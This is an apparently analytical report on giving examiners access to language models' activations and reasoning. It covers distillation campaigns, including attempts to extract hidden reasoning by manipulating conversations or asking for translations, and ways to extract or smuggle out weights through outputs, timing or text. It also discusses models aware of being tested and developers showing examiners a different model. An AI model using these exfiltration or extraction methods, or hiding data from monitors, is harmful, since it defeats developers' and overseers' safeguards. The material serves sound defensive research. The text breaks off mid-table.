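Access to activations would make it much easier to tell what the developer changed. If a prompt produced the same activations as last week through block 10 but different ones from block 11 onwards, the developer must have changed something in block 11. A new hidden prompt would change the activations from the first attention layer onwards.

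### What an interpreter loses

These leaks give competitors fragments of the training recipe, and they give examiners even less of what they need. With a good interface, an examiner can show that a representation is present and that the model uses it, but not which data or reward produced it. Michaelov and colleagues say that questions about the role of training data often require some combination of the data, checkpoints and gradients. There are three main methods for answering these questions.

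**Influence functions** estimate how a model would differ if one training example had counted slightly more or less. Let *f* be something measurable about the model, such as its probability of giving a certain answer. If training had given example *z* a small extra weight ε, then *f* would have changed by about

−ε ∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, ℓ(*z*, θ) is the loss on the example, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss.

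For example, a model with a single parameter θ has to predict the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with a loss of ½(θ − *z*)² for each number *z*. Training sets θ to their average, 3. The gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and *H* is 1, so extra weight ε on that example moves θ by 3ε. Removing one of three examples corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the formula predicts that θ will fall to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the drop, because removing a third of the data isn't a small change.

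For Pythia 160M, *H* would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need the training examples, since the formula contains a gradient for each one. An outsider could write a text and use the developer's server to compute its influence, but the result would only indicate the effect such a text would have if it were in the training data.

**Comparing checkpoints** narrows down when a behaviour arose. If the behaviour appears once during training and then stays, a researcher with 1,000 checkpoints can find the two between which it appeared by testing about ten, halving the range each time. They can then examine the data or rewards that the developer used between those two checkpoints. A behaviour that is absent from the base model and present after reinforcement learning probably came from the later training. Researchers who can only query the finished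 model have no earlier checkpoints to compare it with.

**Comparing random seeds** separates what the recipe produces from what arises by chance in a single run. If a circuit appears in all five models trained with the same recipe but different seeds, the data and architecture probably make it likely to form. If it appears in only one, another run might well have produced a model without it. At the price estimated earlier for Olmo 3, five full runs would cost about $14 million, so researchers mostly do this with small models. Outsiders can't do it without the recipe unless the developer runs the training for them.

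### Whether inference is enough for safety

A developer could reply that safety doesn't depend on a model's training history. Whatever training did to the model is now in the weights, and it can affect an answer only through the activations, so an examiner who watches the activations has access to everything that matters.

This is a good argument about detecting what a particular model does now. The evidence of unspoken test awareness in Claude models came from activations, and it would mean the same whatever data had caused the awareness. But the argument holds only if the examiner's tests are sound, which the training record can help show. Michaelov and colleagues point out that overlap between training data and test questions can drastically change a model's behaviour. A model may therefore pass a safety test only because it saw the test during training.

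The argument is weaker when the developer wants to fix a problem. If Anthropic had only trained away Claude Opus 4.6's habit of switching languages and left the faulty examples in the training data, the next model trained on them could have picked up the same habit.

Predicting what further training will do takes more than inference as well. If the developer takes one small step of size η to reduce the loss *L* on new data, a behaviour *f* changes to about

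*f*(θ) − η ∇*f*(θ) · ∇*L*(θ)

The second term depends on the new data and on gradients, and an examiner who has seen only the old model's answers knows neither. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) gives a practical example. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 refuse to produce long word-for-word excerpts from copyrighted books when asked directly, but fine-tuning made them produce such excerpts again. Tests of the original models' answers would have suggested that the problem was solved. An examiner with access to activations might have found that the text was still there, but not which fine-tuning data would bring it out.

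An examiner's findings therefore apply to one version of a model. The leaks are useful here because outsiders can use a test like that of Chauvin and colleagues to learn when a new version needs examining.

### Summaries and searches

A developer can answer some questions about its data without sharing the data itself. The least revealing option is to publish a summary of sources, languages, topics and filters. Outsiders can partly check this summary against the tokenizer, but the Llama case shows that a mismatch may have an innocent explanation.

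Searches are more useful to an examiner with a specific suspicion. Shi and colleagues searched OLMo 2's full training data using infini-gram, an index that quickly finds exact sequences in very large collections. For each candidate text, they calculated what fraction of its 13-token sequences appeared in the data. A text of 100 tokens has 88 such sequences, so if 22 appeared, its overlap would be 25%. A developer that keeps its training data private could run the same search on an outsider's test questions and return one percentage for each.

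Unlimited searches would expose the training data. Someone who knew 12 tokens of a private document could try every possible 13th token until the search found a match, then move forward one token and repeat. The developer would have to limit the number of searches or return only rough figures.

Outsiders would also have to trust that the developer had searched everything. They could partly check this using memorised text. If a model can reproduce a long passage that the search doesn't find, the index is probably incomplete. Exact searches also miss paraphrases and translations, so finding nothing is weak evidence that an idea was absent from the data.

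Finding a suspicious document doesn't prove that it caused the behaviour. To test that, the developer could remove the document and others like it, repeat the stage of training that used them, and let outsiders examine the new model through the same interface. Repeating the training is affordable for a short round of fine-tuning, but rarely for pretraining.

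## Copying a model's behaviour without its weights

A competitor can copy a model's behaviour without its weights or training record by training another model to imitate its answers. This is called distillation, and the original model is the teacher and the new one the student. Developers often distil their own models. Black Forest Labs, for example, made smaller open-weight versions of its premium image generator this way, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). The technique also works on someone else's model, because it requires only the teacher's answers.

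### From collected answers to a trained student

The copier usually starts with a base model, the student, which may be open-weight. It writes prompts about the skills it wants, sends them to the teacher, and stores the answers. It can discard bad answers, such as code that fails its tests. It then trains the student to give the remaining answers a high probability by lowering *L*_text, the student's average loss on the teacher's text. This loss has the same formula as the one in the membership tests.

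If the service also returns the teacher's probabilities *p* for every possible next token *v*, the copier can train the student's probabilities *q* to match them over the *T* tokens of an answer:

*L*_prob = (1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) log( *p*ₜ(*v*) / *q*ₜ(*v*) )

Suppose that the text so far is "We spent the summer in" and that only three continuations are possible. The last two columns show how each loss pushes the student's logits if the teacher happens to write "Paris":

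| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from the text | Push from the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Lyon | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Rome | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The text pushes Lyon and Rome down equally. The probabilities push Rome down three times as hard, because the student overrates it more.

With enough answers, a student could learn the same thing from the text as from the probabilities. Averaged over everything the teacher might write, the text loss equals the probability loss plus a constant that the student can't affect (about 0.80 here). Probabilities reduce the number of queries needed. Estimating the 0.70 to within about one percentage point from repeated answers would take about 2,100 queries, while a service that shows probabilities gives it in one. The real saving is smaller, because a student learns from many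 related prompts and doesn't need each probability that exactly.

A copier who can also see activations can add a third loss:

*L*_hidden = (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*M* *s*ₜ − *h*ₜ‖²

*L* = *L*_text + α *L*_prob + β *L*_hidden

Here *h*ₜ is the teacher's activation at some layer, *s*ₜ is the student's at a layer the copier has paired with that one, and α and β set how much each loss counts. The matrix *M* converts between the two layers' widths. The copier trains it along with the student and discards it afterwards.

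A copier can't recover a model's middle-layer activations by averaging many of its answers, because two models can give identical probabilities and still have different activations. For the same reason, a student may not need the activations to behave like its teacher. Text can train any student, but probabilities and activations correspond to individual tokens, so they are easier to use if both models share a tokenizer.

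### What copiers have done with text alone

Three American companies reported attempts to distil their models in February 2026. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
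| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, replies that steer around censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from proxy services that spread requests over many accounts and replaced the ones Anthropic banned. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. A single prompt, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst, looked harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, which revealed the copying. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new one within 24 hours.

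DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which produces rewards for reinforcement learning. The student model then learns from Claude's grades without imitating its prose. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* lists grading answers, writing example answers and comparing pairs of answers among the common uses of a stronger model in later training, all of which need only the model's ordinary outputs.

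Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google recognised the attack while it was happening. It attributed such attempts generally to private companies and researchers around the world, and had seen none by state-backed hacking groups against its frontier models. In the same week, OpenAI alleged in a memo to a House committee, quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from.

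The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata that matched staff profiles and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Even if every count is right, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the student models improved.

Better evidence on that comes from a model release that was delayed when copying got harder. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one anonymous source, but if the account is right, Z.AI was gaining more than a little from distillation.

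Distillation doesn't replace the rest of training, though, so the copiers still had to build a base model or use an existing one. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the three campaigns against Claude yielded about 32 billion tokens in total, less than 1% of the 5.5 trillion in Olmo 3's main training run.

### Government action

The US government has so far criticised distillation more than it has regulated it. ASIS International reported that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, circulated a memo accusing foreign actors, particularly China, of industrial-scale distillation campaigns. H.R. 8283, a House bill against distillation, had not passed by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to adopt it. Some expected the government to respond to distillation by adding Chinese developers to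 the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that it had not done so by October.

In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones, and recommended penalising illicit extraction. China had already threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

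The most concrete measure is a Commerce Department rule that, since 19 November, has required licences that limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule doesn't mention copying, but *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains why it matters for copying too. The abilities of a student model, which is trained on another model's outputs, depend partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain and partly on how much computing power it has to train on them.

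### Reasoning traces, shown and hidden

The text that a reasoning model writes before its answer is part of its computation, because each token becomes input for the next. Showing this text exposes part of the model's inference, and companies already do this to different degrees. Gemini's users normally get a summary of the reasoning. METR, as an evaluator, got GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning.

Developers summarise the reasoning because the full version is better training material. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's defences, reports that a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. OpenAI ran a similar comparison on coding and defensive security, and students trained on exact traces again did better, even after some reinforcement learning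 (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

Summaries evidently don't stop copying, since 71.8% is still a high score. These two figures don't include the student's score before training, so we can't tell how much of the 71.8% came from the summaries.

Copiers have tried to recover the hidden reasoning traces. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces plausible reasoning, but it may differ from what the model originally wrote. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in early July 2026 and sought the original reasoning. The operators manipulated conversations so that the model would reproduce its protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

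Both companies responded by restricting what customers can do with a conversation's history. If someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI's service now drops the reasoning that followed it. Classifiers also check whether the model is leaking reasoning into the commands it sends to other programs. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

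On some models, Anthropic stopped API accounts created after 31 August 2026 from editing the conversation history at all. It also stopped older models from reading newer models' reasoning. Its classifiers block tricks such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic charges for blocked requests, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that Claude Fable 5 passes suspected distillation requests to a weaker model and informs the user. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence suggesting that copiers now harvest 90–99% less data. According to 许, turning copiers away cost the company meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens.

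These figures count only the attempts that the companies know how to recognise. Copiers can also buy conversations from third parties whose customers used the model normally, which Martindale says is much harder to block.

A developer could instead show the traces but alter them. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, 2026) rewrite traces to make them less useful for training, or to embed a watermark that the developer can check for later. Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (*Hiding in Plain Sight*, 2026) address the problem that copiers may notice poisoned traces and discard them.

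Tests of defences against copying have tended to assume that the student, the model trained on the teacher's outputs, does not adapt. *The Distillation Game* lets the student adapt by giving more weight to the most valuable examples. On two sets of mathematics problems, adaptive students recovered substantially more ability than the usual tests had suggested. Defences that need a lot of computation also lost much of their advantage over one that needs little. The latter mixes the teacher with a stand-in for the student during generation and suppresses the outputs that would help the student most.

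### What evaluators lose with the traces

Hiding a model's reasoning removes evidence that evaluators use. Charnock and colleagues point out that when a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills, its reasoning can help show whether it refused, made little effort or lacked the ability. The answer alone may look the same in all three cases. In the comparison of lie detectors described earlier, the monitor that read the models' reasoning also beat the activation probes on trained-in lies, but those models were designed to discuss their secrets in their reasoning.

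A summary is a poor substitute because the evaluator can't tell what it left out. An altered trace could be even worse if the changes affect the passages the evaluator cares about. O'Shei also objects on behalf of ordinary users. People who run AI agents pay for the reasoning tokens, and strange reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

The new restrictions also hinder experiments. Apollo Research edited o3's reasoning, but an outsider can't do this on a service that forbids edits to the conversation history or discards the reasoning after an edit. Legitimate software that shortens long conversations may also need changes, according to Anthropic's help pages. Companies can exempt selected evaluators, as OpenAI did for Apollo, but independent researchers with ordinary accounts can no longer edit the reasoning.

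### Where a student falls short

A student model resembles its teacher mainly on the kinds of prompts the copier tried. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use, so its model would not have learned from that data how Claude handles, say, a medical emergency. Kratsios similarly writes in his memo that distilled models may appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks. A copy also becomes outdated, so copiers have to keep collecting data, as MiniMax's hurried switch to a newer Claude shows.

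Copying a model's behaviour doesn't automatically copy its safeguards either. A copier has no reason to collect refusals, and Anthropic thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its protections against misuse. The copy can therefore be more dangerous than the original even if it is less capable.

An auditor can't examine a student model in place of the original, because the student won't have learned the original's response to a secret phrase that the copier never tried. The student's activations may also be organised quite differently, unless the copier trained it on the original's activations.

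### How much activations would add

A developer deciding whether to expose activations needs to know how much better someone could copy the model with them than with text. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that current theory can't quantify the limits of extraction under different restrictions, so developers have to find out by experiment. The tests by Anthropic and OpenAI varied only the reasoning text.

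There are good reasons to expect that exposing activations would help copiers only a little. Copiers already learn a great deal from text, and they would still need good prompts, a base model and computing power. The last layer's activation adds little for anyone who sees full logits, which are a fixed linear function of the normalised activation. Training a student model to match the middle layers of a model with a different design might even hold the student back, by forcing it to organise its computation in a way that doesn't suit its own design.

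Activations are also bulky. For the 32 billion tokens estimated above, the activations from one layer of a model with a width of 4,096 would take up about 260 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much as the text. An interface for twenty vetted examiners is also much less exposed to copying than a service that anyone can join under a false name.

Access to activations might help a copier a great deal, because student models learned more from full reasoning traces than from summaries of them, and activations record the same computation in still more detail. Activations would help most where the model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, because the text then contains no steps to copy. Explanations from a verbaliser might help for the same reason, since they put some of those unwritten steps into words.

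Richer data could also reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model. Milli and colleagues found that matching gradients took orders of magnitude fewer queries than matching answers, though this was on image classifiers. Companies detect copying largely by query volume, so copying with fewer queries is harder to notice.

A copier who sees the residual stream on both sides of every block can also train a separate imitation of each block. Each one is a small, well-defined problem, with 768 numbers in and 768 out per token in Pythia 160M. The copier can train all twelve imitations at once and then stack them. Small errors might build up from block to block, but a round of ordinary distillation could correct some of them. This approach doesn't need the exact weights, so the obstacles to solving for them offer less protection against it. The volume of activation data wouldn't protect the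 model either if outsiders could train the student on the developer's server.

The effect on copying seems more likely to be small if only a small group of examiners has access and their queries are limited, since a would-be copier can get far more data from the ordinary service. If the interface is open to the public at the scale of today's text services, the results on reasoning traces are a reason to assume the effect is large until someone measures it.

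Anyone with enough hardware could measure it on an open-weight teacher, without a developer's help. They would train copies of one student from the same starting weights, on the same prompts and with the same computing budget, and vary only what the student sees:

- answers alone
- answers and full reasoning
- answers and the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens
- answers and full probabilities
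- answers and the residual stream at one layer
- answers and the residual stream at every layer
- answers and only probe scores or verbal explanations

For each version they would record how many queries it takes to reach a given score on new tasks. If *N*_text is the number with answers alone and *N*_act the number with activations added, the saving is

*m* = *N*_text / *N*_act

If copying from text alone takes a million queries and activations reduce that to 800,000, *m* is 1.25 and exposing the activations hardly matters. If they reduce it to 50,000, *m* is 20, and a campaign the size of MiniMax's would shrink from 13 million exchanges to 650,000. The researchers would have to let the copier tune the losses and try block-by-block training, because testing only a naive copier would make exposure look safer than it is. They should also repeat the test with a student whose design and tokenizer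 differ from the teacher's, as a competitor's usually do.

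## How an interface can limit and prove what it reveals

A developer can put an upper bound on what outsiders learn about its weights by counting the bytes that leave its servers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. The bound holds for any attack, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### The information budget

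Take a model with 70 billion weights stored at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. The weights fill 140 GB. If the model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, an interface that shows the residual stream after every layer sends

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

per token, or about 1.3 MB. The interface has then sent out as many bytes as the weights contain after about 107,000 tokens, the length of a novel. Showing less makes the budget last much longer:

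| What the interface returns for each token | Bytes per token | Tokens until the total reaches 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after all 80 layers | 1,310,720 | 107,000 |
| Residual stream after one layer | 16,384 | 8.5 million |
| 100 probe scores of two bytes each | 200 | 700 million |
| One yes-or-no answer | 0.125 | 1.1 trillion |

If the weights can't be compressed and the total for all users stays well below 140 GB, nobody can recover the exact weights. The margin is needed because someone missing only the last 10 bits has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing them.

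A thief can settle for a compressed copy, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that this reduces the amount of data they have to move. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 35 GB, and the full display exceeds that after about 27,000 tokens. A developer should therefore base its budget on the smallest copy still worth stealing.

Like Bau's download limits, such a budget does little to protect individual parts of the model or prevent imitation. A single matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights is 134 MB, less than a thousandth of the total. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, as before, and four bytes of text per token, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude came to about 104 GB, less than the size of this model's weights.

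Exceeding the budget doesn't by itself reveal the weights. Sending the same prompt a million times returns the same numbers each time, so the repeats add no information. Scores from 100 fixed probes describe only 100 of the 8,192 directions in an activation, however many tokens the researcher sends. Even an outsider who has enough information in principle still needs a method for computing the weights from it. If an interface exceeds the budget, the developer has to check it against each known method of recovery.

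### Testing each limit against the known attacks

The known methods of extracting a model through its interface are solving linear equations for a layer whose inputs and outputs are both visible, recovering a block by feeding it chosen vectors, recovering the output matrix from the logits, and imitating the model. No single limit on the interface blocks all four.

| Limit | What it blocks | What it leaves possible | What the researcher loses |
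|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on queries | block recovery, which takes over a million queries | linear equations, unless the cap is tiny | exhaustive patching and large training sets |
| Noise and rounding | exact copies | approximate copies, after averaging | small effects and single transcripts |
| A few layers only | linear equations inside the blocks | imitation guided by those layers | findings that appear only at other layers |
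| Fixed inputs | attacks that need chosen inputs | linear equations, if the inputs are long enough | follow-up questions |
| Derived results only | direct reading of activations | rebuilding activations from many probe scores | a way to check the tool |
| No write access | block recovery | linear equations, logit attacks, imitation | patching and steering |

**Query caps** have to apply to all users combined. The companies that copied Claude used about 24,000 accounts, so a per-account limit would hardly have slowed them. If the interface shows everything, the cap for the 70-billion-weight model would have to be below 8,192 tokens to keep users from fully determining any of its matrices. If it shows one layer, the cap can be far higher, but still too low for researchers to download enough activations to train a sparse autoencoder.

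**Noise** shrinks when someone averages many readings. If the interface adds a random error of 1% to every number, the average of 10,000 readings has an error of about 0.01%. The server can stop people from averaging repeated readings of one prompt by always adding the same error to that prompt. But someone who solves for a layer uses thousands of different tokens, and the extra equations average out much of the noise. Honest researchers can also average out noise when they train a probe on thousands of statements. The noise mainly hurts someone investigating an incident from a single transcript, who has nothing to average over.

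An interface can add noise to the displayed copy without changing the model's answers. Kim and Lee's image classifiers lost accuracy because the noise that protected them was part of the computation. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also suggests differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to published results. It normally hides whether one person's record was in a dataset, so it is better suited to protecting training data than weights.

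**Showing a few layers** works best if the developer shows everyone the same ones and leaves out both ends of the stream, which expose the token table and the output matrix. But the choice of layers can determine what an examiner finds, as it did in the reward-model audit, so the examiner should help choose them.

**Fixed inputs** stop people from learning more by sending more queries. Suppose the developer publishes all activations for one text of 5,000 tokens. That leaves at least 3,192 of the 8,192 input directions of every matrix unexplored, but it shows exactly how each layer treats every combination of the 5,000 inputs. A copy built from this could work quite well on similar text. A developer who knows the test inputs in advance can also prepare the model for them, so the examiner should choose them and keep them secret until the test.

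**Derived results** are safer when the set of probes is fixed, because researchers who keep uploading new probes can eventually rebuild an activation. Limiting the number of new probes per token also prevents this, but slows exploratory work.

The server can restrict **write access** by accepting only activations that it recorded itself from real text. This still allows patching but excludes the inputs needed for block recovery.

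### Hiding only part of the weights

Some researchers have tried to protect a model by keeping only its most valuable weights secret. Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, split each chosen weight matrix *W* into two matrices that add up to it. A trusted machine keeps one, and a cheap, untrusted machine gets the other and does most of the computing. They make the split with a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple pieces ordered by strength. The trusted machine keeps the strongest pieces. For example:

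```
    W       =    secret part   +   exposed part

| 3  1 |         | 2  2 |          |  1  -1 |
| 1  3 |         | 2  2 |          | -1   1 |
```

The untrusted machine must not see the real activations, or it could solve for *W*. The trusted machine therefore adds a random vector, the mask, before sending anything:

1. The layer's input is (1, 2). The trusted machine adds the mask (5, −3) and sends (6, −1).
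2. The untrusted machine multiplies this by the exposed part and returns (7, −7).
3. The trusted machine subtracts (8, −8), the exposed part times the mask, which it calculated in advance. This leaves (−1, 1).
4. It adds the secret part times the real input, (6, 6), and gets (5, 7), which is exactly what *W* would have given.

The real protocol does this with whole numbers modulo a large prime, where a random mask used only once hides the input perfectly. *SLIP-SEC* proves that an untrusted machine that follows the protocol learns nothing beyond the model's input, its output and the exposed part. The proof assumes that the exposed part is nearly useless by itself. This assumption has experimental support. When Refael and colleagues tried to restore the full model by fine-tuning the exposed part, they recovered only some of its performance.

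SLIP doesn't help with exposed inference, because it protects the weights by hiding the activations. An interface that published the unmasked activations on both sides of a layer would undo that protection.

Earlier schemes put part of the model in a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip, and left the rest on an ordinary graphics card. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five kinds of scheme, which hid the early layers, the middle layers, the late layers, the largest weights or the non-linear steps. The attacker had one realistic advantage, the public model from which the owner had built the private one. The stolen copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies made from the model's answers alone. With nothing hidden, the figure was 4.57, so some of the schemes gave almost no protection.

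Li, Zhang and colleagues blame the order of work, because the owners looked for the secret parts only after training the whole model, which had spread the private information throughout it. TEESlice starts from a public model, freezes it, and trains small private add-ons that stay in the enclave. This was as secure as hiding the whole model and needed a tenth of the protected computation. It suits a hospital that adapts a public model, but not a company whose base model is secret.

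A developer could also publish the weights in a disguised form. TaylorMLP, a 2024 scheme, replaces each feed-forward weight *w* with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates a function near one point:

Θₙ = *w* · φ⁽ⁿ⁾(*x*₀) / *n*!

Here φ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the *n*th derivative of the neuron's non-linear function, and *x*₀ combines a published midpoint with a secret bias. Users can run the model from these coefficients, but it is slower by design.

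*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the scheme with division. Suppose for simplicity that φ(*x*) = *x*², *w* = 5 and *x*₀ = 3. The developer publishes Θ₀ = 5 × 9 = 45 and Θ₁ = 5 × 6 = 30. Dividing Θ₀ by Θ₁ cancels *w* and leaves *x*₀/2 = 1.5, so *x*₀ is 3 and *w* is 45/9 = 5. On six models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attack recovered 99.76–100% of the disguised weights to within 1%. Attacking the largest model took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor and cost $0.22.

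TaylorMLP had no formal definition or proof of security, and Yang and colleagues argue that future schemes need both. The case also favours an interface over a released file, because a company can close a leaking interface, as OpenAI did with its log-probabilities, but can't recall disguised weights that people have already downloaded.

### Running the examiner's code in an enclave

Instead of restricting what researchers ask, a developer can let them run any analysis and restrict what comes out. This needs a place where the examiner's code can meet the weights without either side's secrets escaping. It can be an isolated computer at a site that the examiner visits, or an enclave that the examiner uses remotely. A session in an enclave could go like this:

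1. The developer sends the weights and the examiner sends the analysis code, both encrypted.
2. The chip signs a statement of what software the enclave is running. Both sides check it before they release their keys.
3. The code runs without a network connection.
4. A checking program releases only results of the agreed kind and length, and records them in a log.

In early 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep the weights private during an evaluation, but didn't know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips have since made model size less of an obstacle. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) puts the added delay at roughly 10–20%. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties still have to be online at the same time.

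Jain, Go and Mahajan also point out that the chips encrypt data on its way to the graphics card but leave the weights unencrypted in the card's memory, guarded only by rules about which programs may read them. Someone who can attach instruments to the hardware might get around those rules. CloakLM scatters the weights across memory to make a stolen snapshot harder to interpret. Its creators say this increases the effort needed to steal the weights but does not guarantee secrecy.

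It therefore matters who keeps the machine. If the developer keeps it, the weights are no more exposed than before, but the examiner has to worry that the developer has tampered with the hardware. If a neutral host keeps it, the developer has to worry instead that the weights will be exposed.

### What the permitted results can carry

Code inside the enclave can read every weight, so a dishonest examiner could hide weights in harmless-looking results. The checking program can't recognise every trick, but it can limit the number of different results that are possible. A result with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits:

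| Permitted result | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| "Rises", "falls" or "no clear change" | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Accuracy in whole per cent | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Accuracy as a 64-bit number | 2⁶⁴ | 64 bits, or four weights |
| A probe with 8,192 numbers | 2¹³¹⁰⁷² | 8,192 weights |

Smuggling out all 140 GB through accuracy scores rounded to whole percentages would take about 168 billion results. The extra decimal places are rarely meaningful, so an honest examiner loses almost nothing to the rounding.

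Text is harder to police because there are many ways to phrase a sentence. A 500-token explanation, from a vocabulary of 50,000, could in theory carry nearly a kilobyte. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) covers a related case in which an intruder on a company's server hides weights in the model's ordinary replies. It builds on the fact that a hidden message can't carry more information than the randomness, or entropy, of the text that hides it.

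A verifier who knows the random seed behind a reply can rerun the model and see which tokens it could plausibly have produced. Small rounding differences between machines may leave several candidates for a token. With four candidates, an intruder could hide two bits of stolen data in the choice, but with only one, the intruder couldn't hide anything without being caught. The method doesn't stop theft, but the intruder has to steal slowly or risk detection. A developer could run the same check on a verbaliser's explanations.

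*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a stricter version, in which the most capable model never sends output directly to the outside. A weaker gateway model sends it questions, receives answers of a few bits, and writes the full reply. An interface could handle activations the same way, with the examiner's own model sending yes-or-no questions about them.

Timing and failures carry information too. Code that crashes when a certain weight is positive leaks one bit, and code that waits a chosen number of seconds can leak more. The checking program therefore has to release results on a fixed schedule and treat error messages as results.

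### Committing to a model

Even with a secure interface, a developer could give examiners activations from a well-behaved version of the model and serve customers another, and the examiners couldn't tell from the activations. To rule this out, the developer needs to bind itself to one set of weights without revealing them.

An interface can limit and prove what it reveals by using hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. The developer cuts the weights into chunks, hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. The developer publishes this last hash, called the root. Changing a single weight changes the root, and nobody knows a practical way to find different weights with the same root. If the developer mixes random numbers into the chunks, the root doesn't help anyone guess the weights.

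A root alone proves only that the developer has committed to some data. To connect it to the deployed model, customers and examiners need evidence that the answers and activations they receive both came from the weights behind that root. That evidence can come from a cryptographic proof or the hardware.

### Proving inference with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that committed weights turned a given prompt into a given answer, and reveals nothing else about them. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a system of this kind. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes another, which proves inference in full but doesn't hide the weights. They share the main steps:

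1. The developer replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding can give different results on different machines. Tables replace curved functions such as GELU.
2. It commits to the weights once.
3. It runs the model on the prompt and commits to the intermediate numbers.
4. It derives random-looking challenges by hashing everything it has committed to, so it can't adjust the numbers afterwards to suit the challenges.
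5. It answers the challenges, and anyone can check the answers against the commitments.

The challenges work because an error rarely survives a random test. Take the matrix *W* from the SLIP example, which turns (1, 2) into (5, 7), and suppose that a dishonest server claims (5, 8). The verifier picks random multipliers, say 2 and 3. Applied to the claimed output, they give

2 × 5 + 3 × 8 = 34

Applied to the rows of *W*, they give (9, 11), and multiplying this by the input gives

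9 × 1 + 11 × 2 = 31

The results differ, so the claim is false. The true output, (5, 7), would also have given 31. In arithmetic modulo Sable's prime, which is about two billion, a false output has about a one in two billion chance of passing one such test. Sable draws its challenges from far larger sets. The verifier doesn't need to have *W*, because the proof supplies the combined row and ties it to the commitment.

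Provers have become much faster. zkLLM, from 2024, handled models of up to 13 billion parameters, and newer systems go well beyond that:

| System | Largest model | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
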